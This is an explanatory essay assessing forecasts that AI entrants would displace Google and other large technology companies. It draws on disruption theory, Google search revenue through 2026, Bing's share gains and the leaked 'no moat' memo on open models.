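# Why predictions that AI would displace the big technology companies often failed

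## What was predicted and how to tell whether it came true

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that converses in text. Over the next three years, analysts, investors and engineers made many forecasts about which companies would lead artificial intelligence (AI) and which would suffer from it. A common one was that new firms would ruin Google and the other big technology companies. Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, thought Google might have only a year or two left. By December 2026 the big companies still had their businesses, but two newer firms were among the leaders in AI, so the forecasts have a mixed record.

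The companies under threat were the incumbents, which were already large and profitable before ChatGPT appeared. Five matter most. Alphabet, which owns Google, earns most of its money from advertisements, especially those next to search results. Microsoft sells Windows, office software and Azure, its cloud service (computing power that customers rent over the internet). Amazon runs an online shop and AWS, the largest cloud provider. Apple sells phones and computers, and Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Entrants are companies that came to AI without an established large business. The most important are OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

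In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a 2026 article by Hong. Google is close behind. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, when the two leading models stood at 169. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described this as the closest Google had come to the lead since February. GPT-6.2 Astra also ranks first on GDPx, a newer set of tests in fields such as chip design, law and finance (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leaders. In cybersecurity, the best of them, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is about six or seven months behind.

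### Three claims that forecasters ran together

"AI will kill Google" can mean at least three things. A rival could take Google's core business, so that people stop using its search engine and advertisers leave. Google could lose its technical lead to a company with better models. Or investors could come to value another company more highly. Only the first is displacement in the strict sense, and the other two can happen without it.

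Suppose an invented company, Tarn, sells route-planning software to hauliers, and in January 2023 an analyst predicts that AI start-ups will overtake it by the end of 2026. By then, Tarn's yearly revenue has grown from $4 billion to $5 billion and nine in ten of its customers have stayed. But the best route-planning model belongs to a start-up, and Tarn pays to use it. The prediction was wrong about Tarn's core business but right about technical leadership. If the start-up is also worth $60 billion on the stock market and Tarn $50 billion, the prediction was right about market value too.

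The same care applies to real market values. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) put Anthropic at $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading in November. Apple stood at $5.1 trillion, Microsoft at $3.7 trillion, Alphabet at $3.3 trillion and Amazon at $2.8 trillion. Meta was not among the ten most valuable companies, where the lowest values were about $1.7 trillion. An entrant had therefore passed one of the five incumbents in value, but we can't tell from this whether Meta had lost any advertisers to it.

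Rankings by market value also change for reasons that have little to do with competition. On 30 October 2026 Apple passed the chip maker Nvidia to become the world's most valuable company, though neither had taken the other's customers. Apple's shares fell by 1.2% that day, but Nvidia's fell by 4.2%. The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026) attributed the change to investors seeking safety because they were worried about AI spending.

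### Why a good company might lose: Christensen

Many of the forecasts relied on a theory from *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) by Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School. Christensen argued that good management can itself cause respected companies to fail.

The argument has four steps. First, an incumbent keeps improving its product for its most demanding customers, who pay best. Christensen called this sustaining innovation. Second, the product improves beyond what ordinary customers can use. In 1983 typists had to pause for the computer to catch up; twenty years later an ordinary machine was far faster than most people needed. Third, somebody offers a disruptive innovation, a product that is worse by the usual measure but simpler, cheaper or more convenient. The incumbent has the skill to copy it but chooses not to, because its best customers do not want it and the margins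 look poor. Fourth, the cheap product improves until it is good enough for the main market, and the incumbent fails.

Writers on AI have often used the theory more loosely. The analyst Ben Thompson applied it to the five incumbents in January 2023 and again in mid-2025, in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*. Both times he considered whether AI complements a company's way of making money or undermines it. He judged AI sustaining for Apple and Meta, and mostly so for Microsoft and Amazon. He called it "disruptive" without qualification only for Google, because a chatbot might answer questions better than a search page and still earn less from advertising.

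This case shares the third step of Christensen's pattern, the incumbent's reluctance to damage a profitable business, although in his pattern the newcomer starts out worse. A forecast that Google would fall because of this reluctance is a forecast about its managers' decisions, and it fails if they choose to accept the damage.

### Why an inventor might lose: Teece

In a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often fail to profit from what they invent. His answer in the revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, rests on three conditions.

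Who profits from an invention depends on three conditions. The first is how easily others can copy it. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup is easy to protect, while a mathematical algorithm is almost impossible to protect. Most inventions are harder to protect than their owners would like. The second is whether the industry has settled on a standard design. Until it has, companies compete over designs, and a small firm with a good one can lead. Afterwards, they compete on price and scale. The third is who owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to profit from the invention, such as factories, sales channels and repair services. When copying is easy and the design has settled, the owners of these assets can take most of the profit.

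Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional X-ray pictures of the body. The British firm EMI invented it and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing to use it, which EMI could not provide well. General Electric and a company called Technicare could, and they could also copy the scanner's essential features. General Electric began taking orders in 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost the lead. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. That same year, the collapse of the scanner business led to EMI's rescue by another company.

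For AI, the theory favours companies that already own data centres and have routes to users. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj reached that conclusion about generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. But in the scanner business EMI was the inventor whose work others copied and General Electric owned the assets, whereas Google was in both positions. Its researchers created the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in 2017. Timing is also a difficulty, because in Teece's account complementary assets matter little until a design has settled. The theory is therefore compatible with both an entrant's early lead and its later defeat. Teece supports the theory with cases chosen to illustrate it and does not count how often outcomes fit it.

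### How often disruption theory fits its own cases

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory more systematically in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took all 77 examples of disruption that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had discussed in two books, and asked people who knew each industry what had happened there. There were 82 of these experts, according to King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017). Of these, 58% were academics, 18% had written book-length histories outside academia, and the rest were financial analysts or had worked in the industries.

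The experts answered without knowing that the study was about disruption. They said whether the older companies had been improving their products, whether the products had improved beyond what most customers could use, whether those companies could have profitably made a simpler, cheaper product, and whether they floundered, meaning that they lost significant market share. Where experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favoured the theory.

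| Element of the theory | Cases that fit, of 77 | Cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 24 |
| Improvement outran customers' needs | 17 | 60 |
| Incumbents could have responded | 47 | 30 |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 29 |
| All four together | 7 (9%) | 70 |

The 9% depends heavily on the second row, which limits the number of cases that could have passed all four tests to 17. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, raised this in *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), on the blog Digitopoly. Gans called the second element a side issue, since a company can serve its customers well and still miss a threat. He would look only at the 53 cases in which incumbents were improving, and would ask for a stricter measure of failure than floundering. Baatartogtokh replied that the second element is what lets the newcomer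 in, according to Christensen, and that Christensen and Raynor had handpicked the 77 cases, which gave the theory every advantage.

Gans has a fair point about the second element, but even without it, at most 61% of the cases could fit the remaining three, because only 47 of the 77 had an incumbent able to respond. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman, Vázquez Sampere complained that the theory has more than four elements and that some 80 experts are few for 77 industries. More experts would make the individual judgements more reliable, but adding elements could only lower the number of cases that fit all of them.

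The fourth row matters most for forecasts about AI. Even among the theory's own 77 examples, the incumbent kept its market in 29. The other 62% doesn't show how often incumbents lose their markets in general, because the examples are not a random sample.

### Scoring a forecast

Christensen's own forecasts had a poor record. He expected the iPhone to fail and, as King recounts, later called it disruptive to personal computers, though not to other phones. No outcome can disprove a theory if its proponents can decide afterward what was disrupted. King and Baatartogtokh had a related problem. Their hardest task was deciding whether "disrupted" meant failure, a loss of market share or a loss of leadership.

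To be scored fairly, a prediction must specify a company, one of the three meanings of displacement, and a date. It also needs a measure that suits the claim: revenue or customers for the core business, test results for technical leadership, or market capitalisation for value. The reasoning needs a separate score, because a forecaster can be right by luck, or wrong about the outcome but right about the mechanism.

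In 2010 a technology investor argued that every second people spent on Facebook was a second less on Google, and that every advertisement they saw there was one fewer for Google to show. *Will AI kill Google?*, a 2024 Washington Post article by Ovide, reports that Google's own websites took in nearly $20 billion from advertising in 2010 and were heading for roughly $200 billion in 2024. Judged by that revenue, the forecast was badly wrong about Google's core business. Its reasoning was also wrong, because it treated attention as fixed when the number of people online was growing rapidly and phones kept them there for longer.

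A prediction without a deadline is hard to prove wrong. Bill Gates predicted that AI helpers would handle tasks such as choosing and ordering running shoes, and that people would "never go to a search site again". He gave no date, so in December 2026 we can say only that it has not happened so far. Knowing when a claim was made also helps readers judge it fairly. Steve Jobs said in 2010 that search "hasn't happened" on mobile devices, which was true that year and false a few years later. Teece wrote in the 1980s that IBM might have "irreversibly eclipsed" Apple in personal computers. That looked sound for a while, but IBM left the business in 2005.

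### Reading a share price as a forecast

Investors also make forecasts when they sell shares. Suppose a company is worth V if it keeps its core business, and displacement would destroy a fraction L of that value. If investors put the probability of displacement at p, the company should trade at V × (1 − pL). A fall in the price by a fraction d then implies that the probability rose by about d/L. For example, if displacement would wipe out half the company's value, a 7% drop in a day implies that investors raised the probability by about 0.07/0.5, or 14 percentage points. The formula is approximate because the old price already reflected some risk of displacement. If investors had started at 20%, the exact rise would be 12.6 points.

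The weak part of the calculation is L, which nobody observes. If displacement would destroy only a quarter of the company's value, the same 7% fall implies a 28-point rise in the chance of displacement; if it would destroy everything, the rise is 7 points. The calculation also assumes that the whole fall comes from fear of displacement. Investors may instead expect the company to keep its customers but earn less from each, or to spend heavily on defending itself, or they may be selling shares of all kinds that day. For Nvidia's 4.2% fall in October 2026, with L at one half, the formula gives a rise of more than 8 points in the chance that a rival takes Nvidia's business, even though the reported worry that day was AI spending. A share price also doesn't show when investors expect displacement to happen, or why. The result is best treated as an upper estimate of how much more likely investors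 thought displacement had become, and used only when the news that day was plainly about a rival.

### Which forecasts people remember

Any collection of old forecasts is biased toward confident predictions that failed, because they make good stories. Ovide gathered the predicted Google-killers of 2010 because the predictions had been wrong. Cautious forecasts are duller and less often remembered. In 2024 Amit Mehta, the judge in the American monopoly case against Google, wrote that AI might someday fundamentally alter search, "but not anytime soon". Few people would think to include such a vague forecast in a list. Some of the louder forecasters also had something to gain. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said AI had a good chance of pushing Google search aside, and Google's lawyers told the court that new technology might ruin the company, which helped their case.

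Famous forecasts overrepresent failures, so the share of them that failed is a poor estimate of how often forecasters fail. Christensen's 77 cases have the opposite bias, because they come from a search for incumbents that fell. A sample would partly correct for these biases if it included predictions that an incumbent would survive as well as predictions that it would not, along with the companies that AI did ruin.

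## The forecast that chatbots would destroy Google's search business

Google earns most of its search revenue when people click on ads, which advertisers bid to place on the results page. A chatbot answers the question directly, so people have less reason to click on anything. They might take their questions to another company's chatbot, and Google could prevent that only by building its own and risking some of its ad clicks.

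### Buchheit's deadline

On 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Buchheit wrote on Twitter that Google might be "only a year or two away from total disruption" because AI would eliminate the page of search results, where the company made most of its money. Catching up in AI would not save Google, he argued, because it could not "fully deploy it without destroying the most valuable part of their business".

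Buchheit also described what would replace the results page, according to *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines* (Hearing, 2023). The browser's search bar would become an AI that completed a person's thought and offered the best answer. The old search engine would keep working behind it, gathering links and facts for the AI to summarise. Buchheit compared Google to the yellow pages, the printed business directories that Google had made obsolete.

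Buchheit's two years ran out in December 2024. Search advertising brought Google about $54 billion in the last three months of that year, up from about $43 billion in the same months of 2022, so he was wrong about the core business. He was much more accurate about the product, since Google now runs something close to the AI he described, which summarises what a conventional search engine finds. His claim that Google could not deploy such an AI safely had no deadline, and there was little evidence to test it until 2026.

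### Microsoft's price for a point of market share

In February 2023 Microsoft put an OpenAI model into Bing, its search engine. Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for that part of the company, told investors that every percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023) reports that companies spent more than $500 billion on digital advertising in 2022, and that about 40% of that, or roughly $200 billion, went to search.

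Ockenden expected better answers to bring Bing new users and keep existing ones searching for longer. Microsoft would also learn more about what a person wanted, so it could show fewer advertisements and charge more for each. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, accepted that an AI answer cost more to produce. But Microsoft had such a small share of the search market that nearly every extra search would add to its profit. The risk Buchheit described for Google was small for Microsoft, which had little search revenue to lose.

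Ockenden valued each point of search share at $2 billion but never said how many points Bing would win, so the figure can't be judged as a forecast. Bing then gained little share. At the launch Google had almost 93% of the search market and Bing just over 3%, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft doesn't need to catch up to Google to make billions*, which used estimates from the traffic-measurement firm StatCounter. A year later Bing had 3.4%, Sherwood News reported. Microsoft's quarterly revenue from search and news advertising had grown by 8%, or about $240 million, to $3.2 billion. Over a full year, that increase would come to just under $1 billion. At $2 billion a point, that is the value of about half a point of share, or less if some of the increase came from growth in the whole market.

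StatCounter put Bing's share of the search market at about 4% in 2025. *ChatGPT failed to kill Google Search* (Molla) puts Google's share at about 90% in mid-2026. If Bing had gained all three points that Google lost, they would have been worth $6 billion a year at the 2023 rate of $2 billion a point. Google's search revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost $7 billion higher than a year earlier.

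### Gartner's 25%

The research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that the volume of traditional search would drop 25% by 2026, as chatbots and other virtual agents answered queries instead. Alan Antin, the analyst responsible, explained the number to Kantrowitz in *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* ChatGPT then had about 100 million monthly users, too few to make much difference to more than 8 billion searches a day. But if Apple built a chatbot into the world's more than 1.5 billion iPhones, people could change their habits without downloading or subscribing to anything. Gartner's analysts put rough probabilities on events of this kind and, after starting with a higher number, arrived at 25% through "internal debate".

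Kantrowitz was sceptical because Bing had gained hardly any share in a year of intense publicity and ChatGPT's growth had levelled off. People might also use search engines to find websites and chatbots to satisfy curiosity, with only a modest overlap. Search Engine Journal listed seven objections, the best of which was that Gartner had assumed search engines would not change. Some of the others look weaker now, such as the claim that AI search could not pay for itself because an AI chat cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google cut the unit cost of running its Gemini models by 78% during 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). The critics were right that search would not collapse, but some also expected that AI would not become part of it.

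Gartner was wrong if its forecast is judged by total queries. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in October 2026 that queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years. But the forecast was about "traditional" searches, and Antin told Kantrowitz that a search on Perplexity, an AI search start-up, would count as replacing one. A question to Google's own chatbot-style search page might count too by that rule. Google's published figures don't separate such questions from the rest, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast was right in this narrower sense. Even if it was, it would have been little use to the marketers Gartner was advising, because clicks on Google's advertisements were still rising in 2026.

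The event Antin had in mind did happen in a way, but it benefited Google. By February 2026, Apple had agreed to base its next AI models on Gemini.

### One month of searches in Safari

In May 2025 Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified in the US antitrust case against Google. He said searches in Safari, Apple's browser, had fallen in April for the first time in 22 years, and he thought people were using AI instead. Investors treated this observation about one month as a forecast. Fortune reported that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% during the day and finished about 7.5% down. CTV News put the loss at more than $170 billion.

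Google replied that its total queries were growing, and that this included "an increase in total queries coming from Apple's devices and platforms" (*Google Disputes Apple VP's Claim of Safari Search Traffic Decline*, 2025). Both companies may have been right. Cue was talking only about Safari, while Google's statement covered all searches from Apple devices, including those that iPhone owners make in Chrome or Google's own app.

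Neither Cue nor Google was a neutral witness. Google paid Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine. Evans (2025) pointed out that this gave Cue a motive to describe the market as already competitive, so that the court would leave the arrangement alone. Google had conflicting interests, because falling searches would have helped its defence in court but hurt its share price.

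The 7.5% fall in Alphabet's share price gives a rough measure of investors' alarm. If displacement would halve the company's value, the fall implies that investors raised the probability of displacement by about 15 percentage points. That estimate is probably too high, because Cue had also given them a reason to sell that was separate from the loss of users to chatbots. He said Apple was considering a redesign of Safari that could end its partnership with Google, as Khan (2025) noted in *Alphabet*.

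Khan thought the reaction was overblown, and the figures supported that view for more than a year. Google's search revenue grew faster in each of the next three quarters. Investors who sold because they expected an early decline were wrong about the timing, though they could not have learned much about it from one month's fall in one browser.

### How Google responded

Google declared a "code red" in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In February 2023 it advertised its first public response, a chatbot called Bard, but Bard got a fact wrong in the advertisement and Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% in a day (Silverio, 2026, *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?*). That April Google merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. The combined group built the Gemini models, which Google first released in December 2023, and Google later renamed Bard after them.

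Google then put the models into search. In May 2024 it launched AI Overviews in the United States, placing AI-written summaries above the ordinary results. In 2025 it added AI Mode, a separate page that works like a chatbot, where people can ask long questions and follow-ups. By mid-2026 AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users and AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion, according to Molla. In October Pichai said that Google was merging both with ordinary search into one product, Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

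Google put AI answers at the top of its most profitable page, unlike the failed incumbents Christensen describes, which turn down a new product because it earns less than the old one. For a long time, Google sold little advertising alongside them. In February 2026 Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, was still describing early experiments, such as advertisements below AI Mode's answers and a trial of special offers from shops. Google did not say until October that it was taking advertising in AI Overviews and AI Mode worldwide.

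### Search revenue from early 2025

Google's search advertising revenue grew 10% in the first quarter of 2025, and growth then sped up for four quarters in a row. The table's dollar figure for the second quarter of 2026 is an estimate based on the growth rate.

| Quarter | Search revenue, $ billion | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 50.7 | 10% |
| Q2 2025 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Q3 2025 | 56.6 | 15% |
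| Q4 2025 | 63.1 | 17% |
| Q1 2026 | 60.4 | 19% |
| Q2 2026 | about 63 | 17% |
| Q3 2026 | 63.35 | 12% |

In spring and summer 2026, the forecast looked wrong. When Pichai (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that search revenue had grown 19%, the research firm Forrester wrote in *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* that if Google's search business were dying, the numbers would show it, and they did not. Molla wrote that the fears about Google had not materialised. Growth then slipped to 17% in the second quarter, which Pichai (2026) still presented as momentum in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. In the third quarter it fell to 12%, below the 15% that analysts had expected. Revenue was nearly flat between the second and third quarters of 2026, whereas it had risen by more than $2 billion between the same quarters of 2025.

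A filing with US regulators shows where the slowdown came from. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks (clicks on advertisements) rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price per click rose 4%. Revenue from clicks is the number of clicks times the average price, so it grew by about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123), which matches the reported figure.

In the first nine months of 2026, clicks rose 11% and the price rose 4%, which together give growth of about 15%. The price also rose 4% in the third quarter, so the slowdown came from clicks. Clicks grew only 8% that quarter, so they must have grown roughly 12% or 13% in the first half of the year to average 11% over the nine months.

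Queries, meanwhile, were growing at their fastest rate in five years, though Google did not disclose the rate. If queries grew by more than the 8% rise in paid clicks, the average query led to fewer paid clicks than a year before. With query growth of 15%, for example, paid clicks per query would have fallen by about 6% (1.08 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.94). The calculation is approximate because Alphabet's count of paid clicks also includes those in Gmail, Google Maps and its app store.

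### Whether Google could deploy AI without destroying search

Buchheit's claim about deployment can now be tested, because Google has deployed AI in search on a very large scale. For more than a year after it began doing so, the evidence went against his claim. Search revenue grew by 17% in the last quarter of 2025. The division that contains search, YouTube and Google's other consumer products increased its operating profit by 22% and kept about 42 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit.

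Buchheit's side got its first good evidence in October 2026, when Schindler told investors that AI Mode earned less from its queries than ordinary search did, and that this was one reason for the slowdown. The other reasons he gave were currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) pointed out that Google did not reveal how much less AI Mode earned. Schindler added that most AI Mode queries were incremental, meaning that they added to ordinary searches rather than replacing them.

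Lower earnings per query do not necessarily mean lower total earnings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary search earns Google 5 cents on average, and that of every 100 AI Mode queries, 40 replace an ordinary search and 60 are extra. The 40 lost searches would have earned $2. If an AI Mode query earns 3 cents, the 100 queries earn $3, which is $1 more than before, even though Google's average query now earns less. If an AI Mode query earns only 1 cent, Google earns $1 less than before.

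Let r be what an AI Mode query earns as a fraction of what an ordinary search earns, and let s be the fraction of AI Mode queries that replace ordinary searches. AI Mode raises revenue when r is greater than s. If Schindler is right that most of these queries are extra, s is below one half, so AI Mode would raise revenue if its queries earned half as much as ordinary searches, and perhaps if they earned less. Without Google's figure for r, outsiders can't tell whether AI Mode raises revenue.

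Three things could shift that break-even point. AI answers may cost more to produce, so revenue can rise while profit falls. The searches that AI Mode replaces may be unusually valuable, such as product comparisons, in which case counting them understates the loss. Some of the people who moved to AI Mode would otherwise have left for ChatGPT. If 15 of the 40 replaced searches would have gone to a rival anyway, only 25 count as losses caused by AI Mode, and the break-even point drops from 40% to 25%. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, made this last argument in Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026). He said Google was cannibalising its own product but had to, "because if they don't, somebody else will".

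Bank of America's analysts tried to work out how much of the slowdown was due to AI. They estimated that, excluding currency movements, growth had slowed by three percentage points from the quarter before. They attributed two of those points to a harder comparison with the previous year, which left about one point for AI and all other causes. They also reported that, according to Google, the shift towards AI Overviews had held revenue back slightly. They thought the effect was probably larger outside the United States, where Google had only begun to put advertisements in the summaries.

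But a hard comparison doesn't explain why growth fell three points short of forecasts, because analysts already knew the previous year's results when they predicted 15%. The shortfall comes to about $1.7 billion for the quarter, and AI may well have caused some of it. The search-marketing writer Duane Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, judged that all but one of the causes Google gave were temporary.

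If AI Mode were doing serious damage, Google would probably pull it back. Two days after Schindler's remarks, an X user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared, and *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) considered whether this was a retreat or a test. One post is weak evidence of a retreat, and Google was still adding advertisements to AI Mode at the time.

AI has not destroyed Google's search business, which still grew by 12% after the company had put AI in front of billions of people. Google itself now supports Buchheit's weaker claim, that AI answers earn less than the page they replace.

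### The fall of October 2026

Investors were more pessimistic. On 29 October 2026 Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since the company's listing in 2004, erasing about $482 billion of market value. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*, reported that Bank of America now valued the search business at about ten times its yearly earnings. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, traded at 18.7 times earnings, and energy companies, the cheapest sector, at 13. A multiple as low as ten usually means that investors expect profits to stagnate or shrink.

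The multiple depends on a lot of guesswork. Google search has no shares of its own, so the analysts had to divide Alphabet's price between search and its other businesses, especially the fast-growing cloud division. Overvaluing cloud would make their estimate for search too low. The one-day fall is also hard to convert into a probability of displacement. If displacement would erase half of Alphabet's value, a 12.6% fall would imply that its probability had risen by about 25 percentage points. But the same results showed that the company was spending more cash than it took in, which may explain part of the fall.

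Analysts and academics disagreed about the fall in the share price. David Wagner, a fund manager, said that investors worried about AI needed to see search growth speed up (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, told Marketplace that the market had overreacted and that Google had usually found ways to make money from new features. Justin Post of Bank of America cut his share price target from $430 to $380 but still advised clients to buy when the shares cost about $290.

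But a month later, on 30 November, Alphabet's shares rose about 7% as investors gained confidence in its AI, according to the German market report *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026). Even so, Silverio found that the shares were down almost 6% for the year, only the second time in a decade that they had fallen from January to November.

Bard's mistake in 2023 and Cue's testimony in 2025 were weak grounds for selling, and search revenue kept growing after both. The share price fall of October 2026 deserves more weight because it came after Google itself reported a slowdown.

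### Why chatbots and search can both grow

People ask more questions when asking is easier, but many of the forecasters assumed a fixed supply, in which every question to ChatGPT was one fewer for Google. Someone who would never have typed a paragraph about a rash or a tax form into a search box may type it into a chatbot, and Google loses nothing when they do. People also use both. In a February 2026 survey by the research firm Forrester, 71% of consumers had used Google in the past month to look for products to buy, and 26% had used ChatGPT. Respondents could be in both groups, so the percentages are not shares of a single market.

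Silverio concluded that AI had made search a bigger market and shrunk Google's share of it. Suppose that people once asked 100 questions online, 90 of them on Google, and now ask 150, with 105 on Google. Google's queries would have grown by 17% while its share fell from 90% to 70%. The usual measures of market share would not show this decline, because most compare Google only with other search engines. Google's 90% share in 2026, for example, excludes chatbots. Half of American adults now use chatbots, and a quarter use them every day.

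Record query growth doesn't prove that people rely on Google more than before, because AI Mode may change how many queries a person makes. Alphabet says that a significant portion of AI Mode queries lead to a follow-up question. If Google counts each follow-up as a query, a person who used to search once and open three links might now make four queries to learn the same thing. But AI Mode queries are also about three times as long as ordinary ones, and one long question may replace several short searches. Independent estimates of visits to Google's site, from the measurement firm Similarweb, are a useful check. They dipped slightly after ChatGPT appeared and had recently risen when Molla wrote in mid-2026.

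### Queries and visits to websites

Website owners have fared much worse than Google, and their complaints are easy to mistake for evidence that search is in decline. AI Overviews can lead people to search Google more but click through to websites less, because the summaries often answer their questions on Google's own page.

Lichtenberg reports that a Pew Research Center study published in July 2025 found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in about 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to a page without one. The summaries may not account for the whole gap, since Google may show them mainly for questions that a few sentences can answer. Pew also did not measure Google's advertising revenue.

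Alphabet's accounts contain another sign of trouble for websites. In the third quarter of 2026, Google showed 14% fewer advertisements on other companies' sites and apps than a year earlier. Its advertising service for websites shrank, while its service for apps grew. This is consistent with websites losing visitors, though publishers may also have changed how they sell advertising.

Antin had expected this. When Kantrowitz objected that a 25% fall in search would also mean a decline of the web, Antin agreed that individual web pages might well matter less. Websites took much of the loss that Gartner had predicted for search engines. Under pressure from regulators, Google let publishers opt out of the summaries, but Molla doubted that many could manage without appearing in a search engine with 90% of the market.

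### What would still prove the forecast right

The forecast was wrong about the two-year deadline, but it could still come true later. The clearest sign would be a year-over-year fall in paid clicks that lasted several quarters. Paid clicks are a better measure than revenue because Google can make up for lost clicks for a while by charging more for each one. If clicks fell by 5% and the price per click rose by 5%, revenue would barely change, but advertisers would be paying the same money for fewer customers and would have good reason to advertise elsewhere.

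Year-over-year growth in Google's search revenue will be easy to misread for the next two quarters because it will be measured against the strong results of the winter of 2025–26. Growth over two years is a fairer comparison. It was about 31% in both the first and second quarters of 2026 and about 29% in the third (1.15 × 1.12 = 1.288). If search revenue grows by only 10% year over year in the fourth quarter, journalists will probably report another slowdown, but two-year growth will still be about 29% (1.17 × 1.10 = 1.287). Year-over-year growth of 5% in that quarter would be a real deterioration.

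AI Mode's earnings are the best test of Buchheit's reasoning. Until October 2026 Google had hardly tried to sell advertising in it outside the United States, so low earnings were to be expected. If AI Mode still earns much less per query than ordinary search after a year or so of worldwide advertising, and has begun to replace ordinary searches instead of adding to them, Buchheit's reasoning will have been correct, although the change will have been slower than he predicted.

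Even that would not strictly be displacement, because the clicks would have disappeared inside Google's own product. A rival can take the business only if advertisers have somewhere else to spend their money, and OpenAI has begun to sell advertisements in ChatGPT. Evidence of displacement would be shoppers moving there from Google, which would narrow the gap between 71% and 26% in Forrester's survey, and advertisers moving their budgets after them.

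## The forecast that free, open models would leave the big companies without an advantage

Buchheit expected Google to lose its users to a better product. A few months later, a Google engineer predicted in an internal memo that AI models would become so easy to copy that neither Google nor OpenAI could charge much for one. SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023), citing Bloomberg, named the engineer as Luke Sernau, who posted the memo in early April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May for the research firm SemiAnalysis, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away.

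### The memo's four premises

Sernau's first premise was that outsiders finally had a good model to work on. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in several sizes, but restricted access to its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Somebody leaked them about a week later. Within roughly two weeks of the leak, hobbyists had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and at a practical speed on a MacBook.

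The second premise was that adapting such a model had become cheap. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, normally adjusts all of its weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to add to them. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full correction contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead learns two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, and multiplies them to get a correction of the right size. Together, the two tables hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the full correction.

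In exchange for the saving, this correction can combine only eight independent patterns of change. Sernau argued that corrections can be added together, so that two can hold sixteen patterns and many people's cheap improvements might eventually amount to a full retraining. Sernau thought that fast work on small models, at about $100 per correction, would beat slow work on giant ones.

Third, Sernau thought the small models were already close to ChatGPT. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) describes a chart in the memo of scores that OpenAI's GPT-4 had given to other models' answers. With ChatGPT's score set at 100%, the original LLaMA scored 68%. Of two versions that university researchers had fine-tuned, Alpaca scored 76% and Vicuna, which had cost $300 to train, scored 92%. Google's Bard scored 93%.

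The last premise was that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Secrecy could not protect Google either, since its researchers kept leaving for other companies and took what they knew with them. Sernau advised Google to publish some of its own models and build on outsiders' work.

The fourth premise depends on the third, which was weak. Sernau admitted that the method behind Vicuna's score was "suspect". A model can sound like ChatGPT in a short chat answer without being able to do what ChatGPT does. SemiAnalysis later tested models from that period on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, scaling the scores so that the best model of the period got 100 on each test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. Meta's Llama 2, released after the memo and five times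 the size of Vicuna, averaged 39.9. Open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024.

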